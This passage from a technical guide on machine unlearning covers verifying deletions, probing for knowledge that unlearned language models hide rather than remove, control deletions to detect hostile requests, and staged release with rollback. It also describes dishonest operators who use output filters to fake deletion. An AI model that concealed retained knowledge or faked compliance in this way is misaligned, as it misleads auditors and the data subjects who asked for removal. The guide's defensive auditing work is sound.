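RUV often misses incomplete deletions. When the operator removed only three-quarters of the requested items, RUV still accepted 84.2% of class deletions and 64.7% of other deletions. A pass is evidence that the operator unlearned much of the requested data, but it doesn't show that all of it is gone or that the rest of the model is intact. The auditor needs the original model and the deleted items to run the test, and has to trust that the operator deploys the model it submitted. Cryptographic proofs could establish which procedure the operator ran, but they work only for very small models.

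RUV's published tests used image classifiers. For language models, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how knowledge can remain inside a model that never expresses it. The last layer gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities. Adding the same number $\lambda$ to every score changes nothing:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(z + \lambda \mathbf{1}) = \operatorname{softmax}(z).$$

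A model's output does not depend on an answer stored along a direction in its representation that raises all scores equally, but someone who reads the representation can still find the answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues read the representation by training a new last layer on part of the forget set and testing it on the rest. In one example, a model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party, but a decoder attached to an earlier layer produced the correct year, 2005.

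Shone and Dunlap (2026) conclude in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it. According to 新智元's news report on that work, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers compared the probabilities that 23 unlearned models gave to the full text of each answer option, instead of asking the models to choose a letter. Fourteen of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. An operator with white-box access can run this comparison with little compute.

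Hidden knowledge matters most when an operator plans to publish the parameters. Shankar and colleagues report that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against attackers who can read the parameters and adapt their attacks to the unlearning method, so the operator would have to design its own test.

### Snapshot, control deletion and comparison

Before deleting anything, the operator should save a snapshot of the model, the forget set, the settings and the results of every test. Both RUV and the before-and-after comparisons depend on it. The snapshot contains the material to be deleted, so the operator should encrypt it, restrict access and set a date to destroy it.

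The operator then runs the requested deletion on one copy and control deletions on others. A control deletion uses the same method to remove the same number of records, chosen at random from data nobody has asked to delete. These records should resemble the requested ones in type, length and class, so that an honest request to delete unusual data does not look suspicious.

Suppose the model answers 85% of questions about protected diseases correctly before any deletion. It scores between 81% and 84% after each of 19 control deletions, but 61% after the requested deletion. If the request were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the lowest of the 20 scores. The size of the gap makes an ordinary explanation even less likely. If the controls had also fallen to about 61%, the unlearning method would be the likely cause, and the operator would have no reason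 to suspect the requester.

Running nineteen control deletions is practical if each takes a few minutes of gradient ascent, but not if each requires fully retraining a large model. With only two or three controls, the operator can still recognise a collapse, but not a small difference. Even with controls, the operator cannot detect damage to subjects it does not test.

If the comparison shows unusual damage, or the material requested for removal can still be recovered, the operator should change the method or repair the model, then repeat both sets of tests.

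### Staged release and rollback

A hosted service can first send a small share of its traffic to the new model. This catches faults that affect many users but is less likely to reveal targeted harm. Suppose the service answers ten million questions a day and sends 1% of them to the new model. If one question in 200,000 concerns the damaged subject, the new model will receive about 3.5 such questions a week. If one user in a hundred reports a wrong answer, the operator will probably receive no reports that week. The operator should therefore keep testing the model with its own questions about protected entities during the trial.

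A slow release also means that most users continue to receive the old model, which contains the data to be deleted. The operator has to complete the tests and the staged release within the legal deadline for the request. A staged release gives little protection for an open-weight model, because the operator cannot withdraw downloaded copies.

If a fault appears, the operator can roll back to the snapshot, but this may undo valid deletions. If a release combined 30 requests and one was hostile, the rollback also restores the influence of the other 29 people's data. The operator should treat the rollback as a short emergency measure, then redo the 29 deletions on the snapshot, separately from the suspicious one. Smaller batches reduce the number of people affected.

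The operator may be unable to repeat those deletions. Retraining needs only the data that remains, but gradient ascent needs the data to be forgotten (the forget set). If the operator erased the forget set on the day of release, it cannot run gradient ascent again. An operator that uses a method like gradient ascent therefore has a practical reason to keep the forget set in restricted storage until the staged release is over. It is unclear how long a data protection authority would accept this for personal data.

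During a rollback, an output filter can stop the old model from showing the deleted material. The dishonest operator in Zhou and colleagues' experiments used a similar filter, so an honest operator should tell the affected requesters that their data is temporarily back in the model and when it will be removed again. Once the new release is stable, the operator should destroy the snapshot, the stored forget set and the control copies, which still contain the data requesters wanted removed.
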